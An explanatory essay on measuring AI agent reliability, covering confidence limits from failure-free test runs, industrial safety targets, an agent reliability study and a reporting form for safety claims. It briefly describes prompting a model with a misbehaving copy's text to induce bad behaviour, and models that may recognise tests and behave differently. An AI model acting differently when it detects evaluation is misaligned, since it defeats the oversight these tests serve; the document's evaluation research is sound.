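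Real language models respond to their prompts, so the assumptions may be roughly right for them. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract a bad component from Llama 2, a chat model from 2023, so they trained a copy to behave badly and prompted the original with the copy's text. After a few sentences, the original began to behave badly too. So a developer who has measured a failure rate of one in a billion on ordinary queries can't assume the same rate for someone trying to cause the failure.

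## What an evaluation should report

Suppose a developer tests an agent 3,000 times and it never fails. The true failure rate may be zero, or just too low to show up in that many runs. The developer can't tell which, but can calculate how high the rate could plausibly be.

### What a clean test shows

If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $n$ runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The *95% upper limit* is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

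$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives $p\approx 3/n$. After 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an agent that ran a million times a day would fail about 1,000 times a day.

The limit means that if the true rate were higher than 1 in 1,000, a test of this size would have no failures less than 5% of the time. It isn't an estimate of the rate, which may be far lower. Nor does it mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1 in 1,000, since that would depend on what was plausible before the test. For 99% confidence, the limit is about $4.6/n$. If the test contains one failure, the 95% limit rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. A perfect score, such as InferenceGuard's with one of its two language models, is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs.

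If the agent fails and the developer repairs it, the count of failure-free runs has to start again. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. The only way they see to become confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

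### Similar prompts

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 prompts, each repeated 100 times, and that 5% of the prompts users send make the agent fail every time. A random choice of 30 prompts includes none of these with probability $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. The test then records no failures, although the true failure rate is 50 times the 0.1% upper limit given by the formula. For failures that depend only on the prompt, $n$ is 30, and the upper limit is about 10%.

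If every prompt carried the same risk, $n$ would be 3,000. Most real cases are somewhere in between, and we can't tell where from a test with no failures to compare. An evaluation should therefore report the number of different prompts as well as the number of runs. A developer who can do 3,000 runs and wants the overall failure rate should use 3,000 different prompts, drawn at random from real use.

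Angell and colleagues found that harmless changes in a prompt's wording can change the chance of harm by orders of magnitude, so testing rewordings is more informative than repeating the same prompt. But testing 100 rewordings of a refund request still provides no information about requests on other subjects.

The test also has to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. Language models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes. If a language model behaved well only when it recognised a test, more tests of the same kind wouldn't show how it behaves in real use.

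### One failure in a billion hours

Some requirements are too strict to confirm by testing. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. The $3/n$ formula also applies to hours of operation, so establishing a 95% upper limit of one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

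In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also do the calculation for someone who starts with no idea how reliable a program is. After $t_0$ clean hours, this person should give the program a probability of

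$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

of running for another $t$ hours without failing. After 1,000 clean hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To get the chance of failure in the next 10 hours down to one in a billion, the tester needs 10 billion clean hours.

Finding and fixing faults is a slow way to reach such levels, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first and later repairs achieve less. In data that Littlewood and Strigini took from the testing of a command and control system, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in six other programs to the level needed for the 10-hour flight, and found that the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000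 years to appear, depending on the program.

Testing is more practical for a system that handles few inputs, if each test is quick. If a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls from 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second to 1.3 years for one with a single input a day. Developers can also test agents faster by running many copies at once. If each run costs a dollar, establishing an upper limit of one failure in a million runs costs three million dollars, and a limit of one in a billion costs three billion. Importance sampling and forecasts can estimate smaller rates for less money, but they need further assumptions.

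Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheaper computers had made very large simulated tests possible, but the doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment works and whether the program that marks the results is right. For language models, that program is often another language model. If it misses half of the failures, the true upper limit on the failure rate is about $6/n$.

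A developer's record is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose a company has built ten systems by the same method, all ten met their target, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand. A formula in Littlewood and Strigini's first paper then gives the next system a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target.

### What industrial targets refer to

The aviation target is a rate per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year lifetime could meet it and still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, so the target isn't excessive. However, Littlewood and Strigini cite it as excluding software faults. Nobody could demonstrate such a low failure rate, so DO-178B, the guidance then in force for aircraft software, accepted other evidence. They criticised it for this because they considered that evidence insufficient.

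The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in industry. It has four safety integrity levels, of which SIL 4 is the strictest, and it measures them in two ways:

| Mode of use | Limit for SIL 4 | Clean test needed for a 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on demand, at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown | Fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
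| Acts continuously or often | Fewer than 1 dangerous failure in 100 million hours | 300 million hours |

The two limits are about equally strict over a year. A system that runs continuously at the second limit has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of failing dangerously in a year, and a shutdown system at the first limit that has to act once a year has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

A target is therefore nearly meaningless without its mode of use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the SIL 4 limit as a probability of $10^{-5}$ without specifying whether that is per demand or per hour. Per demand, it would be ten times stricter than the standard's limit, and per hour it would be a thousand times looser.

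For an agent, the natural unit is often a run, but a different unit can be more useful when some runs carry much more risk than others. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of flight control, where the danger is greatest at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour.

### Success once and success every time

If an agent can try a task $k$ times, "success" may mean that at least one attempt succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, or that all of them do, which they call pass^k. For an agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent run, the probabilities for eight runs are

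$$1-0.1^8=0.99999999\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.9^8\approx0.43.$$

The first measure is right if someone can check the results and keep a good one, as with a program that has to pass a set of tests, and the second if every run counts, as when an agent pays eight invoices.

An average success rate of 90% doesn't determine either measure, so the tester has to repeat each task to find them. If an agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, both measures are 90% for any number of runs.

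An attacker needs only one success. An attack that works 1% of the time has an 87% chance of working at least once in 200 independent attempts. A developer who reports how often attacks succeed should therefore also report how many attempts each attacker had.

### A study of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles customers of an airline. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail on purpose. From the results they calculated twelve metrics:

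| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and similar costs |
| Robustness | How much of its success the agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change and when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
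| Safety | How many runs break no rule, and how serious the violations are |

The outcome consistency score for each task is $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of its runs that succeeded. With five runs, five successes score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the metric measures only whether the outcome is the same each time.

Over the two years, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run, and the smaller language models were often at least as consistent as the larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when an instruction was reworded. The newer agents stated their confidence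 more accurately and broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

They set the temperature to zero for the language models that allowed it, so the variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They acknowledge that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. They also tested only one way of building the agent for each set of tasks, and used a language model to judge safety.

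The safety results provide little information about rare failures. For an agent that broke no rules in 130 runs (five runs of each of 26 tasks), the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate would be about 2.3% if all the runs were independent, and about 11% if violations depended only on the task.

### Whether to average

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into one score but report safety separately. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have a high average score, so they treat any decline in safety as a problem that better scores elsewhere can't offset.

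Their safety score is itself an average, though. It is

$$1-(\text{share of runs with a violation})\times(\text{average severity of those violations}),$$

with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits the most serious kind of violation on 1% of runs scores 0.99. So does an agent that commits minor ones on 4% of runs. If the serious violation is a leak of customer data and the minor one a rude reply, few companies would consider these agents equally safe. A table with the number of violations at each severity would avoid the problem, and Rabanser and colleagues do provide such a breakdown for τ-bench.

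An evaluation has good reason to report averages when losses are measured in real units, such as dollars. A shop that processes millions of refunds can add up the cost of its mistakes, and the best agent is then the one with the lowest expected cost. Counting violations alone would be worse, because it would treat a one-dollar error the same as a thousand-dollar error.

But the average cost in a test may be a poor estimate of the true expected cost. Suppose one run in 100,000 causes a loss of 10 million dollars. This adds 100 dollars to the expected cost of every run, but a test of 3,000 runs has a 97% chance of containing no such loss. An evaluation can still use expected cost if it multiplies the upper limit on the rate by a separate estimate of the damage. With 3,000 clean runs, the limit is 1 in 1,000, so the expected cost could be as high as 10,000 dollars per run. That is far above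 the true figure, but it shows the company that the test was too small for the stakes.

### Risk claims in words

Companies often describe their largest risks without numbers. In its report, for example, Anthropic argues that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". A conclusion can be stronger than each piece of evidence for it, but how much stronger depends on whether the pieces could all be wrong for the same reason. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that engineers often combined different kinds of evidence about software informally and unconvincingly.

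According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that report, the company's risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". Without numbers, readers can't tell whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that others could clearly verify or refute.

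An outside review can supply some of what is missing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The reason for the rating matters as much as the rating, because an argument from limited capabilities may not hold for the next model.

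The probability that a language model has a hidden flaw is not a failure rate per run, because every copy of the model would share the flaw. A 1% chance that the flaw exists may mean a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of thousands of failures at once. Clean runs are no evidence against a flaw that only some future event will trigger. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini recommend treating doubt about a claim as a separate probability and stating each claim with the confidence it deserves.

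### A reporting form

A short form can collect what a reader needs to judge a safety claim. Most of its items follow from these sources. Littlewood and Strigini's papers support stating what the probability is over, which assumptions the claim needs, how many clean runs there were, and how confidently those runs limit the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a proof applies to a formal description of a product, not the product itself, so the form includes an item on the gap between the two. Butler and Finelli's requirements include a time horizon, such as a 10-hour flight, and Rabanser and colleagues argue for reporting severity.

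The recommendations to report the exact property and its grade are inferences from the earlier distinctions between properties and between grades of guarantee. The advice to count different prompts and to report how each assumption was checked is also inferred, as is the idea of combining all these items in one form.

The example is an invented agent that answers customers of an online shop and issues refunds, in 20,000 conversations a day. The shop makes one claim about refunds and another about privacy:

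| Item | Refunds | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Property | No conversation leads to refunds of more than $200 in total | No conversation reveals another customer's address |
| Grade of guarantee | Sure, in the formal description of the payment service | Probability of at least 99.95%, with 95% confidence |
| What the probability is over | Nothing, since the claim covers every message the agent could send | Conversations like last month's, and the random choice of the agent's words |
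| Horizon | Each conversation, however many there are | One conversation of up to 40 messages |
| Assumptions, and how the shop checked them | The agent has no other way to pay. An engineer reviewed its permissions | Future customers behave like last month's (not checked). The judge notices leaks: it found all 200 that testers planted |
| Runs and upper limit | 500 attempts to exceed the cap on the live service, all refused | 6,000 conversations with different customers, no leaks found. Upper limit: 1 in 2,000, or 10 a day |
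| Severity | At most $200 per conversation, or $4 million a day | One address per leak, which nobody can take back |
| Gap between what was proved or tested and what is deployed | The description leaves out retries after a lost connection, which might pay twice | The live agent can also send email, which the tested version couldn't |

The form makes some weaknesses easy to find. The refund guarantee has the strongest grade, but it limits each conversation separately, so an attacker who opened thousands of conversations could still cost the shop millions. A daily cap would prevent this. The possible double payment matters more than the 500 refused attempts, because none of those attempts involved a lost connection.

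For privacy, the judge caught all 200 planted leaks, which gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the share of leaks it misses, provided that real leaks look like the planted ones. Allowing for missed leaks barely changes the limit of 1 in 2,000, but the guaranteed confidence that both limits hold is only 90%. The email tool is a bigger problem because the 6,000 conversations provide no evidence about leaks by email.

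If the shop also wanted to promise that every customer eventually gets a reply, it would have to add a deadline, such as one hour, before it could report how many runs were clean.

Suppose the shop wants at most one leaked address a month. With about 600,000 conversations a month, it would need 1.8 million without a leak. The live agent reaches that number in 90 days, but by then it may have leaked addresses, and any missed alarms would make the record look better than it is. The shop would also have to restart the count whenever it changed the language model.

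Changing the design could achieve more than testing for longer. The shop could let the agent read only the logged-in customer's record. If no other address can reach the agent by any route, it can't look one up and reveal it, whatever it writes. The claim about privacy would then have the same grade as the one about refunds, and the shop would mainly need to check that the database enforces the restriction.
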